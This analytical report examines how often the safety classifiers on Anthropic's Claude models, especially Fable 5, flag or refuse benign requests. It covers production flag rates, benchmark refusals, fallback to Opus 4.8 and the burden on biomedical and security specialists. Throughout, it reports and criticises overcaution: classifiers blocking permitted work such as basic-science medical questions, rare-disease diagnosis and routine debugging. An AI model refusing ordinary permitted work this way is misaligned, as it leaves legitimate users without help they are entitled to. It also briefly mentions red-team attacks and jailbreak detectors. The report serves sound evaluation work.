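Anthropic made all of these measurements, and nobody outside the company can repeat them because only Anthropic holds the traffic. It also has a commercial interest in low numbers. But it published the 44% and the 26.05% alongside the 0.38 points, which suggests it was not reporting only good results.

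### The 0.05% rate on Sonnet 4.5

The lowest measured figure in the table comes from a much larger body of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their two-stage system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning the classifiers recorded their decisions on live requests without acting on them. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the final flag rate was 0.05%, or one query in 2,000.

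At that rate, someone who sends 20 queries a day would see a flag about once every 100 days if flags were spread evenly across users. The flags are almost certainly uneven, because some people ask about pathogens far more than others. Most users would therefore see even fewer.

A shadow deployment measures the flag rate without changing what users do. Users who hit a real block may rephrase the question, resend it several times or give up, and each reaction changes the count. The 0.05% rate excludes these effects, so it may differ somewhat from the rate once the blocks are real. December may also be an unusual month, since universities and laboratories are closed for part of it.

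The paper's main text gives the month-long window for the production rates, but a caption in the appendix gives the first week after deployment. The rate is so low that the choice of window probably makes little practical difference to an ordinary user.

The comparison with the earlier system is more doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.38% as a "refusal rate" on production traffic, but Anthropic's first announcement called it an increase in the refusal rate. The increase leaves out conversations that the model would have refused anyway. A full refusal rate would include those conversations, and a flag rate would include the ones that both the model and the classifiers would have stopped. Either rate would be at least 0.38%, so the change of wording, taken alone, makes the older system look better than it was.

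Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, which usually gives a lower rate. This change of unit alone may account for some of the apparent improvement from 0.38% to 0.05%.

Anthropic nevertheless compared the two numbers and announced an 87% drop. The paper contains a better comparison, because Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design and measured it on production queries. It refused 0.073% of them, so the newer system's 0.05% is a drop of about 32%. Two intermediate designs refused slightly fewer, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The researchers accepted the final system's slightly higher rate because it was harder to attack and took much less compute to run.

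These four rates support the argument better than the 87% does. They come from four classifier systems on several Claude models, and all are below one query in a thousand. Here too the researchers aimed for a low rate, setting the thresholds of the earlier systems to flag about 0.1% of WildChat. The classifiers flagged production traffic no more often than WildChat, which is some evidence that a developer can predict and control how often narrow weapons classifiers interrupt general use.

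The paper also describes how Anthropic's researchers paid outsiders to attack the classifiers. Some participants apparently used their access for other things, so to count only real attack attempts, the researchers included a participant's queries only if the classifiers had refused more than 5% of them. They evidently expected someone using the model for ordinary purposes to stay well below that.

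### The sessions without fallback on Fable 5

A low rate on Fable 5 would be stronger evidence than a low rate on Sonnet 4.5, because Fable 5's classifiers block much more. Anthropic stated its launch figure in two ways, saying that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions and that early data showed no fallback in more than 95%.

The result does support the premise that few people ask about the blocked subjects. Most biology and chemistry requests fell back at launch. If more than half of the sessions containing such a request therefore had a fallback, and fewer than 5% of all sessions had a fallback, then fewer than 10% of sessions contained a biology or chemistry request. The real share was probably lower, since the 5% also includes cybersecurity and distillation flags.

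The figure is also well below the benchmark rates from the same period. Fable 5's classifiers intervened in 20.9% of its trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than four times the ceiling for sessions. Trials and sessions differ, but each covers a whole piece of work, so comparing them is fairer than comparing trials with queries.

Even so, "less than 5%" is much less reassuring than one query in 2,000. The true rate could be 1% or 4.9%. At 4.9%, a person with two sessions a day would get the weaker model about three times a month, which most people would notice.

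Anthropic doesn't say whose sessions these were, how many it counted or how it defined a session. It published the figure on launch day, so the data must have come largely from before the general release. The early testers it names include Stripe, which processes payments, and IMC, a trading firm. If companies like these supplied most of the sessions, software and finance were probably over-represented, and students and scientists under-represented. Early testers also tend to give a new model long and difficult jobs, which have more chances to trigger the classifiers. The sample could therefore be biased in either direction, and Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown that would show which.

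Some early experience with Fable 5 was worse than the average suggests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a newsletter article from launch week, reports that its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and was switched to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

One question can't establish a rate. But a schoolchild or a person on a diet might ask something like it, and the argument depends on such people never coming near a blocked subject. A classifier that covers most of biology will sometimes block questions about nutrition, gardening or a sore throat. The quick change is more encouraging, and fits Anthropic's promise at launch to reduce false positives as fast as it could.

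The launch figure was out of date within weeks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic responded with the 1 July cybersecurity classifier, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

This classifier's extra false alarms in coding and debugging complicate the argument, because debugging is ordinary use. A programmer with no interest in security can't avoid these flags by staying away from a blocked subject. If many of the new flags fell on such programmers, their flag rate could have risen sharply even though their requests had not changed. The "less than 5%" figure predates the new classifier, so it doesn't measure the increase.

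### The 0.03% estimate for model development

Anthropic's lowest figure is for the safeguard against helping others develop frontier models. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It added that the vast majority of coding work would be unaffected. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the passage.

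Anthropic's estimate was a forecast for the first version of the safeguard, which weakened Fable 5's answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's activations as it ran, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Users got no notice of these interventions (Fortune, 2026), so they couldn't count them to check the estimate.

The first version never sent users to another model, so a session in which Fable 5 deliberately gave a weaker answer about training a language model would still have counted among the 95% with no fallback. If the 0.03% was roughly right, accounting for these sessions would hardly change the total, but they would be exceptions to Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 performed like Mythos 5 in every session without a fallback.

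After an outcry from AI researchers, Anthropic told WIRED that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff", according to Willison's post of 11 June. The replacement for the first version works differently and may affect a different share of traffic, so the 0.03% figure may not apply to it.

The estimate is very reassuring for most organisations, since more than 99.9% of them would hardly ever have met the safeguard if Anthropic was right. The average is a poor guide to how often the rest met it. If they made up 0.1% of organisations, sent an average amount of traffic each and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests. If they each sent ten times as much traffic, it would have affected 3%. The lower figure is more plausible because large AI developers probably send far more traffic than a typical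 customer, but it is still a hundred times the published average of 0.03%.

### Production figures since the launch

Anthropic has since narrowed some of the classifiers, and its later statements point to fewer mistaken flags. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier in August 2026. It specified in detail which benign uses to exempt, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The company says the retrained classifier flags "many fewer" benign biology requests than at launch, while still catching harmful and dual-use research in general.

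In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before. This is a large improvement in the classifier that had been interrupting routine programming, but the figure is relative, so its effect on the overall flag rate depends on how common those false positives had been. If 5% of sessions had a flag and half of those sessions were cybersecurity mistakes, a 60% cut would lower the overall rate to 3.5%. If only a tenth were, the rate would fall to 4.7%.

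Anthropic attributes part of the reduction to its decision to let customers use Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities. Allowing these requests removes their flags even if the classifier gets no better at telling harmless work from dangerous work. Users benefit either way, but this part of the reduction lasts only as long as Anthropic allows the requests, and the company already tightened the cybersecurity classifier once, in July.

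## The case that averages hide the burden on scientists and security workers

An average flag rate covers all of a model's users, so it can stay low even while the classifiers block nearly everything a small group asks. Suppose biologists and security researchers account for 3% of sessions, and the classifiers flag all of those but only 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate would be just under 4%, which would fit Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions.

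The average can also fall while nothing improves for that group. A virologist who gets the weaker model in every session for a week will probably stop choosing Fable 5. Her sessions then drop out of both the flagged count and the total. If two-thirds of the specialists in the example stopped using it, the overall rate would fall to about 2% with unchanged classifiers.

In August, Anthropic wrote that it had expected many false positives among legitimate biology users and had known they would find this frustrating. It blocked the subject broadly anyway because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because doing so let it release the model to people in other fields.

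Scientists may also have more to gain from the stronger model than most users. Fable 5 scored only 0.9 points higher than Opus 4.8 (92.9 against 92.0) on 917 everyday agent tasks in a test by Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap on 400 specialist medical questions with images. Fable 5 got about 74% right and Opus 4.8 about 62%, even with Fable 5's refusals counted as wrong.

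### Fallback in the June tests

Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. It recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. That is above Anthropic's ceiling of 5%, though the ceiling is a share of sessions rather than tasks.

Most of these fallbacks came from science questions. The 8% is an average of quite different rates. The rate was 9% on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis recorded only 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of realistic work tasks.

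Vals AI, another testing company, ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback because of a high rate of refusals, "especially on bio and cyber-related questions" (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The fallback mainly affected Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, and two broad academic benchmarks, MMLU Pro and MMMU.

Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article that the AI newsletter The Batch published while Fable 5 was off the market. Vals AI's page gives no figure for the refusals.

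### Two ways of scoring a refusal

An evaluator who gets a refusal can count the task as a failure, or can let the fallback model answer and score that answer instead. Let q be the share of tasks that Fable 5 refuses, a its accuracy on the tasks it answers, and b the fallback model's accuracy on the refused ones. The two scores are:

refusals failed = (1 − q)a

fallback included = (1 − q)a + qb

The score that includes fallback answers is the better guide for people who use Anthropic's apps or have set up fallback on the API, because they receive the same mixture of answers. It is a poor guide to Fable 5 alone, and a good fallback model can hide many flags. The score that counts refusals as failures matches the API's default behaviour, where a flag ends the request. It shows the effect of the flags but understates the model's ability, since questions that never reached the model count as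 wrong answers.

Vals AI published Fable 5's scores both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures, and The Batch compares them. On the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. (Vals AI's own page gives the first figure as 75.15%.) On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

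Each pair of scores gives a minimum and a maximum for the share of questions refused. The difference between the two formulas is qb, the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. For GPQA Diamond, this is 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62 percentage points. Since b can't be more than 100%, Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly.

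The same subtraction for the Vals Index gives a minimum share of only 0.22%, ignoring any weighting of the tests within the index. The true share may be somewhat higher, since a refused task that Opus 4.8 also failed doesn't affect the difference. If Opus 4.8 got three-quarters of the refused tasks right, the share would be about 0.3%. The same model refused more than a third of the science questions, but someone who read only the index would conclude that refusals hardly matter.

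Some evaluators instead drop the refused tasks. Tessl's 917 tasks, for instance, leave out 26 that Opus 4.8 finished and Fable 5 refused. This measures how well the model does when it answers, but the remaining tasks are no longer a random sample. Okonkwo and colleagues found evidence of this on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 questions, including 215 that all three other models in the study got right, so the classifiers were evidently removing many easy questions.

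### The puzzle in Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of long professional tasks from 55 fields, including law, finance, engineering and the life sciences. It reports that Fable 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 22.0% of the distinct tasks in a public set of 152. The main results do not show how often Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5.

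The Batch reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It also reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had handed work to Opus 4.8. The combined pass rate is 22.0%, the same figure that Sun and colleagues give.

These numbers are inconsistent. If w is the share of tasks with a fallback, the composite should be 22.8(1 − w) + 17.6w. Setting this equal to 22.0 gives w = 0.8/5.2, or about 15%. Given rounding in the published figures, w could be between 13% and 17%, or 21 to 26 tasks. A share of 35% would be 53 tasks and would give a composite of 21.0%.

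The 35% may count every task with any flag, while the 17.6% covers only those where Opus 4.8 did much of the work. The flagged tasks as a whole would then need a pass rate of 20.5% to match the composite score, which is possible. Repeated runs could also explain the mismatch, because a task flagged in one run out of three might count as refused even though the other two had no flag. The Batch notes that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs, and different people could easily have counted differently.

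Neither explanation is confirmed, and the 35% shouldn't be used as a measure of how much work Opus 4.8 did. The pass rates support a figure of about 15%, which is still a lot for a benchmark where science and security are only some of the fields.

The pass rates of 22.8% and 17.6% also can't show how much worse Opus 4.8 is, because they come from different tasks. The flagged tasks may have been harder.

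### Which biology questions Fable 5 refuses

Okonkwo and colleagues give the most detailed outside count. They sent 6,845 questions from eight biomedical benchmarks to Fable 5 through the API in July, without fallback, and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
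| PubMedQA | Findings of research papers | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | Medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist board exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist cases with images | 400 | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Medical scans | 429 | none |

On the text benchmarks, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the same questions, so the high rates are specific to Fable 5.

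The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's classifiers caused the refusals. The API falls back to Opus 4.8 only if the customer asks for it, which would explain why Opus 4.8 never took over. This had puzzled the researchers because Anthropic's announcement said it would. The form of the refusals also points to the classifiers. Of the 305 refusals on the MedXpertQA text questions, 266 came back empty and 39 stopped after substantial clinical reasoning, which matches a system that checks the prompt first and then the answer as it is written. The researchers also counted answers containing typical refusal phrases as refusals, so a few of the 1,945 may have come from the model itself.

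The average for MedQA hides a large difference between kinds of question. Questions from Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers basic science such as physiology and pharmacology, made up 92.3% of the refusals but 45.1% of the questions that Fable 5 answered. These shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the rest. The image questions in MedXpertQA show nearly the same split. This suggests that a practising doctor would meet few refusals, while someone who asks how a drug or an antibody works would meet many.

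RareBench is the exception, since each question lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 questions. The prompt had addressed the model as a decision-support system for a specialist. The researchers suspected that this wording might be responsible, so they made it neutral and sent the 1,115 questions again. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them.

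Refusals varied somewhat by type of disease. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of the cases from a collection dominated by severe metabolic disorders of childhood, such as phenylketonuria, but only 48.8% of those from a collection where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases of adults. The paper presents these as rates under the original prompt, but they evidently come from the second run, because the rates for its four collections imply a total of exactly 1,011 refusals out of 1,115 cases. Outcomes also varied within a single disease, as Fable 5 answered two of three Marfan syndrome cases in the same collection and refused the other.

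Each of these rates comes from a single run, and the July tests predate the August update that loosened the biology classifier. But the problem remained in September. LatchBio, which makes software for biological research, tested Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports refusals on every long-horizon task and on nearly all the tasks in the company's therapeutics and biosecurity benchmarks.

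Anthropic intends some of those refusals. Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on how viruses escape immunity, how microbes resist drugs and how pathogens adapt to new hosts. It also refused tasks that LatchBio considered less clearly risky, such as interpreting disease-causing variations in the human genome. A drug developer whose work resembled these tasks could hardly use the model for long projects, whatever the average session was like.

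### Security work

The evidence on security is more mixed. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark of how well one agent directs others, recorded 124 fallbacks during its run of Fable 5. They were concentrated in one scenario involving security and personal data, with hardly any in the others. The scenario's name refers to sorting through captured network traffic, which is routine work for people who defend networks. An average over all the scenarios would hide how often fallbacks occurred in this one.

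The benchmark's score for that scenario can't show how the flags affected the result, because a software fault unrelated to Fable 5 also stalled the scenario and the researchers had to rerun it with Opus 4.8 alone.

By contrast, the software-security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities, read through the conversations and found no safety refusals. Fixing known flaws is a large part of what defenders do, so the claim that Fable 5 is useless for security work is too broad. The classifiers seem much more likely to flag requests to analyze attacks or to find or exploit flaws than requests to fix them.

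Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which appears to have affected a different group of engineers. Mercor, which builds tests of professional work, compares results from before and after the withdrawal in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. On Mercor's software benchmark, APEX-SWE, Fable 5 fell from 61.33% to 59.33% on the part about connecting systems, and from 69.67% to 50.33% on the part about debugging from the records that running software produces.

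Mercor attributes the lost points to the added safeguards. If the safeguards caused all of the second drop, they must have affected at least 19% of the debugging attempts, since each lost success is an attempt they changed. Over the same period, results on Mercor's benchmark of office work barely changed, going from 246 of 480 tasks solved to 243. An average across all three kinds of work would have shown a small decline.

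The situation has since improved for at least some developers. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), which tests models on tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails, remarks that Fable 5.1 "does security work now". The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. But Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes refusals as still frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, and Vals AI again used a fallback model.

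### Missing tests and leaderboard labels

Some outside tests of Fable 5 never took place. Anthropic requires all users of the model to let the company keep their prompts and the answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, whose value depends on keeping some questions secret. The Batch reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have held its private questions, and that it offered to publish results if it could test without Anthropic retaining them. Other evaluators withheld their private prompts for the same reason.

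ARC Prize's decision was therefore unrelated to flag rates, but it left outsiders with one fewer measurement of a model whose results were already hard to interpret.

Leaderboards vary in how much they disclose about fallback. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* lists the model as "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)", and its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* adds "Default Fallback" to the newer model's name. The leaderboards of Snorkel AI, a data company that supports open benchmarks, list only "Fable 5" and "Fable 5.1", so a reader can't tell from the names whether an Opus model produced some of the answers.

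Even a full label doesn't show how often fallback occurred. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens across the Intelligence Index. This can't be compared directly with the 8% for Fable 5 to show that the rate had halved, because the 8% is a share of tasks. If the flagged tasks are mostly science questions with short answers, as they were in June, 4% of the tokens could come from well over 4% of the tasks.

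### Reports from users

Users began reporting on launch day that the classifiers had blocked harmless requests. Interconnects noted that day that examples were already spreading online and judged that the filters "appear quite sensitive". The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* took its headline from one such complaint and reported that Fable 5 was refusing innocuous prompts. The "What is protein?" fallback is a similar case.

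These reports are anecdotal. People post screenshots when a model refuses to answer a greeting, not when it replies normally, so the number of screenshots has no known relation to the rate of refusals. The screenshots may also omit part of the request, such as an attached file or a saved memory that triggered the classifier. Still, a few well-documented cases show that classifiers blocked requests from some people who had no interest in the blocked subjects.

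### The reply that the tests over-sample blocked subjects

Defenders of the low average can answer that most of these tests, like the benchmarks in system cards, contain far more biology, chemistry and security than ordinary use does. When evaluators tested everyday work, they found rates close to Anthropic's: 2% on GDPval-AA and 2.8% in Tessl's comparison (26 refusals against 917 scored tasks). The Vals Index also barely changed.

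This is a good reason not to treat the 8% or the 37.6% as the rate a typical user should expect. It doesn't address the complaint about the burden on specialists, because too many biology questions in a test raise the overall rate without changing the rate on biology questions. If Fable 5 refuses 30% of basic-science questions in a set of 679, it should refuse about 30% of similar questions in a set of ten.

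The word "similar" leaves some room for doubt. Exam writers choose questions that separate good candidates from weak ones, while a working biologist may spend much of the day on plainer requests, such as tidying a table of results or shortening an abstract. Her flag rate could then be well below the benchmark's. This argument is weaker for RareBench, because a list of symptoms with a request for likely diagnoses is close to what a specialist might type.

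Anthropic also offers specialists another way to get access. The Register reports that the company expects cyber defenders to use Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, and that it was setting up a trusted-access programme for selected biology researchers. These programmes help the people they admit, but a graduate student, a small laboratory or a freelance security tester may find it much harder to get in. Until they do, the version they have is Fable 5.

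No outside evaluator can tell how many such people there are, because only Anthropic sees the traffic. If every one of their sessions was flagged, the launch figure implies that they accounted for fewer than 5% of sessions in the early data. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of users who get flags in most of their sessions, which would show whether flags are spread thinly across many users or concentrated in a small group that the classifiers block nearly all the time.

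## Whether a benchmark rate can be turned into a traffic rate

The same classifier can flag a third of a benchmark and a few per cent of production traffic, because an overall flag rate depends on what people ask as well as on how the classifier responds. Someone who knew a benchmark's flag rate for each subject could in principle estimate the traffic rate by reweighting, which means averaging those rates in proportion to each subject's share of real traffic. Anthropic hasn't published the figures this requires, and the method assumes that users' requests in each subject resemble the benchmark's tasks in that subject, which is often false.

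### The overall rate as a weighted sum

Sort all requests into subjects so that each request belongs to exactly one. If wᵢ is subject i's share of the requests, and fᵢ is the share of that subject's requests that the classifier flags, the overall flag rate is

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

The invented example below has only two groups of subjects, and the classifier treats each group the same way on the benchmark as in traffic.

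| | Flag rate | Share of benchmark | Adds to benchmark rate | Share of traffic | Adds to traffic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive subjects | 90% | 40% | 36.0 points | 3% | 2.7 points |
| Everything else | 0.5% | 60% | 0.3 points | 97% | 0.5 points |
| Overall | | 100% | 36.3% | 100% | 3.2% |

The benchmark rate is more than eleven times the traffic rate, and the mix of subjects accounts for all of the difference.

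The example also shows that benchmarks are a poor measure of how often a classifier flags ordinary requests. Ordinary subjects supply less than 1% of the benchmark's flags but about 15% of the flags in traffic. If the classifier flagged 2% of ordinary requests instead of 0.5%, the benchmark rate would rise only from 36.3% to 37.2%, while the traffic rate would rise from 3.2% to 4.6%. A benchmark run is too small to tell those two classifiers apart. Anthropic ran 370 trials for Opus 5 on FrontierBench. If 60% of them were ordinary, a classifier with a true rate of 0.5% would flag about one of those 222 trials. If a classifier flagged none, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.3%.

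The formula also sets an upper limit on a subject's share of traffic. No term in the sum can be negative, so wᵢfᵢ can't exceed F, and the share wᵢ can't exceed F/fᵢ. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If they triggered in 90% of the sessions on some subject, that subject made up at most 5/90, or about 5.6%, of all sessions. If they also triggered in 0.5% of the other sessions, the limit falls to 5.0%.

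The same inequality limits the flag rate for a subject whose share of sessions is known, since fᵢ can be at most F/wᵢ. A subject that makes up 10% of sessions can have a flag rate of at most 50%. For a subject with 1% of sessions, the formula gives 500%, so it doesn't limit the flag rate.

Comparing a benchmark rate with a traffic rate can show how much the two mixes of subjects differed. Suppose that classifiers flag only sensitive subjects, and flag them equally often in both places. The ratio of the overall flag rates then equals the ratio of the sensitive subjects' shares. Fable 5's launch figures were 20.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials and under 5% of sessions, so sensitive subjects would have to be less than a quarter as common in the sessions as on the benchmark. That is easy to believe, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

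Without the launch figure, though, nobody could have worked out the traffic rate from the 20.9% benchmark rate. A classifier could produce that benchmark rate by flagging every attempt at a fifth of the tasks or a fifth of the attempts at every task. If sensitive subjects make up 3% of traffic, a classifier that flags only those subjects would flag about 3% of it, while one that flags all subjects equally would flag about 21%.

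### What people ask about

Published estimates of the share of traffic that concerns science differ by a factor of more than a hundred. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, a news summary of Anthropic's data, reports that scientific tasks grew from 6% to just over 7% of Claude use between the start of 2025 and August. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) counts nearly 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced science and mathematics. ChatGPT users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University article *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. On those figures, advanced science and mathematics make up about 0.05% of messages.

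Neither category matches what a classifier screens. The Claude figure presumably includes physics and social science, which Fable 5's classifiers have little reason to block. OpenAI counted only research-oriented prompts that need at least graduate-level expertise, which leaves out a question like "What is protein?" With the invented flag rates from the table, the overall rate is 0.5% if 0.05% of traffic is sensitive, and 6.8% if 7% is. The higher result is above Anthropic's launch ceiling. If science made up 7% of those early Fable 5 sessions, that ceiling means the classifiers intervened in at most about 71% of the science sessions.

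OpenAI also reports that the roughly 1.3 million people who discuss these advanced topics send about 3.5 times as many messages as the typical user. If such a group made up 1% of users, it would send about 3.4% of messages, so the weights in the formula depend on whether the developer counts people or messages.

Programming's share of use varies widely between products. UNU puts it at 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. In the March edition of the Economic Index, its series of reports on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) puts computer and mathematical tasks at 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February. The categories aren't identical, and one figure counts messages while the other counts conversations, but the gap is probably too wide for these differences to explain fully. A cybersecurity classifier that flagged 2% of programming requests and nothing else would flag about 0.08% of all requests with the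 ChatGPT mix and 0.7% with the Claude mix.

The mix of requests differs even between one company's products. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported in September 2025 that API customers do more coding and office work than Claude.ai users, and coding has since continued to move from Claude.ai to the API. The topic shares in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leave out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI expects them to understate technical use. A traffic rate measured on a company's apps may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for its API customers.

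The mix can also change within months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes some of the change to winter holidays and to new, more casual users. It measured Sonnet 4.5's 0.05% flag rate in December, between those two samples. Personal use also varies within the week, from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, according to the June edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026).

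These figures cover all of a company's models, but people tend to pick the stronger ones for technical work. On paid Claude.ai accounts in February, users chose Opus models for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. If Fable 5 attracts the same kind of work, technical subjects make up a larger share of its traffic than of Claude traffic as a whole, and a conversion based on the overall mix will probably give too low a rate.

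Researchers who can't see a developer's logs often use WildChat instead, but its mix of uses is different again. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classifies 14.7% of WildChat's Australian conversations as practical guidance, compared with 28.8% of ChatGPT use in OpenAI's global figures. Some of that gap may come from how Australians use chatbots rather than from WildChat itself.

A developer can measure flag rates by subject on its own traffic, so it doesn't need a substitute. Anthropic had done this by December 2024. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that sorts conversations into clusters by topic. In a sample of Claude.ai conversations, Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged 60% of a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages are the fᵢ in the formula. They come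 from older classifiers that enforced Anthropic's general usage policy, so they don't apply to Fable 5, but the method would.

Anthropic also found flags on tasks few people would think to test, such as helping with a résumé and discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. A benchmark without such tasks doesn't measure how often they are flagged, so reweighting its results can't account for them.

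### Differences within a subject

Even with the right mix of subjects, a conversion fails if a classifier flags benchmark tasks and users' requests on the same subject at different rates. Let bᵢ and tᵢ be subject i's shares of the benchmark and of traffic, and let fᵢ and gᵢ be its flag rates in each. The difference between the overall rates then splits exactly into two sums:

benchmark rate − traffic rate = Σ(bᵢ − tᵢ)fᵢ + Σtᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ)

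Reweighting removes the sum that contains (bᵢ − tᵢ), which comes from the mix of subjects, but leaves the sum that contains (fᵢ − gᵢ), which comes from differences within subjects. In the invented example, reweighting predicts a traffic rate of 3.2%. If the classifier flagged only 30% of users' sensitive requests because they were simpler than the benchmark's, the true rate would be 1.4%.

Sharma and colleagues' classifiers flagged 26% of GPQA's chemistry questions but blocked only 3.4% of the WildChat chemistry queries. The model itself refused another 3.6%, some of which the classifiers might also have flagged, so their flag rate on WildChat was between 3.4% and 7.0%. The GPQA rate was therefore roughly four to eight times too high as a prediction of the WildChat rate.

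Using narrower subjects reduces the problem. Fable 5 refused MedQA's basic-science questions about ten times as often as its other questions, so a conversion should weight the two groups separately. But dividing FrontierBench's 74 tasks among ten subjects would leave about seven per subject, too few for a useful estimate. Anthropic's system card lists the benchmark's fields without giving the number of tasks in each, so readers can't do the calculation from the card alone.

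*Available Guardrails* (2026) demonstrates the same limit experimentally in systems that answer only when they are confident enough. The researchers used CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant that includes some outside the assistant's scope. When they raised the out-of-scope share to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting to the exact new mix restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. In another test, they kept the mix of requests the same but changed the outcomes associated with them. Reweighting couldn't help there because the change wasn't visible in the requests. Fresh labels helped but roughly halved the share of requests answered.

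For a flag rate, the equivalent of collecting fresh labels is running the classifier on a sample of real requests from each subject. Calculations from the benchmark results can't replace this sample.

Benchmark rates can also be too low. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Four of the detectors read a model's internal computations, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is. They tested each detector on four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set every detector's threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users that they treated as harmless.

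A detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Because the researchers set each threshold on only 200 prompts, chance could raise a rate to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher.

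Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts removed most of the excess flags, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. On the model Vicuna, the detector GradSafe caught an average of 74% of attacks with the Dolly threshold and 41% with the ToxicChat threshold. A developer that wants to keep its flag rate low in real use may have to accept a similar drop in detection.

These are research detectors on small models, and commercial classifiers may behave more predictably. Cunningham and colleagues tuned three systems to flag about 0.1% of WildChat. That rate was 1.4 to 2.8 times the rate on production traffic, a much smaller error than the one from GPQA. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise found that thresholds carried over better between two collections of real users' prompts than from curated prompts to real ones. At least for narrow weapons classifiers, a rate measured on public chat logs,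 unlike one measured on difficult exam questions, is a usable estimate of the traffic rate.

### From single exchanges to long sessions

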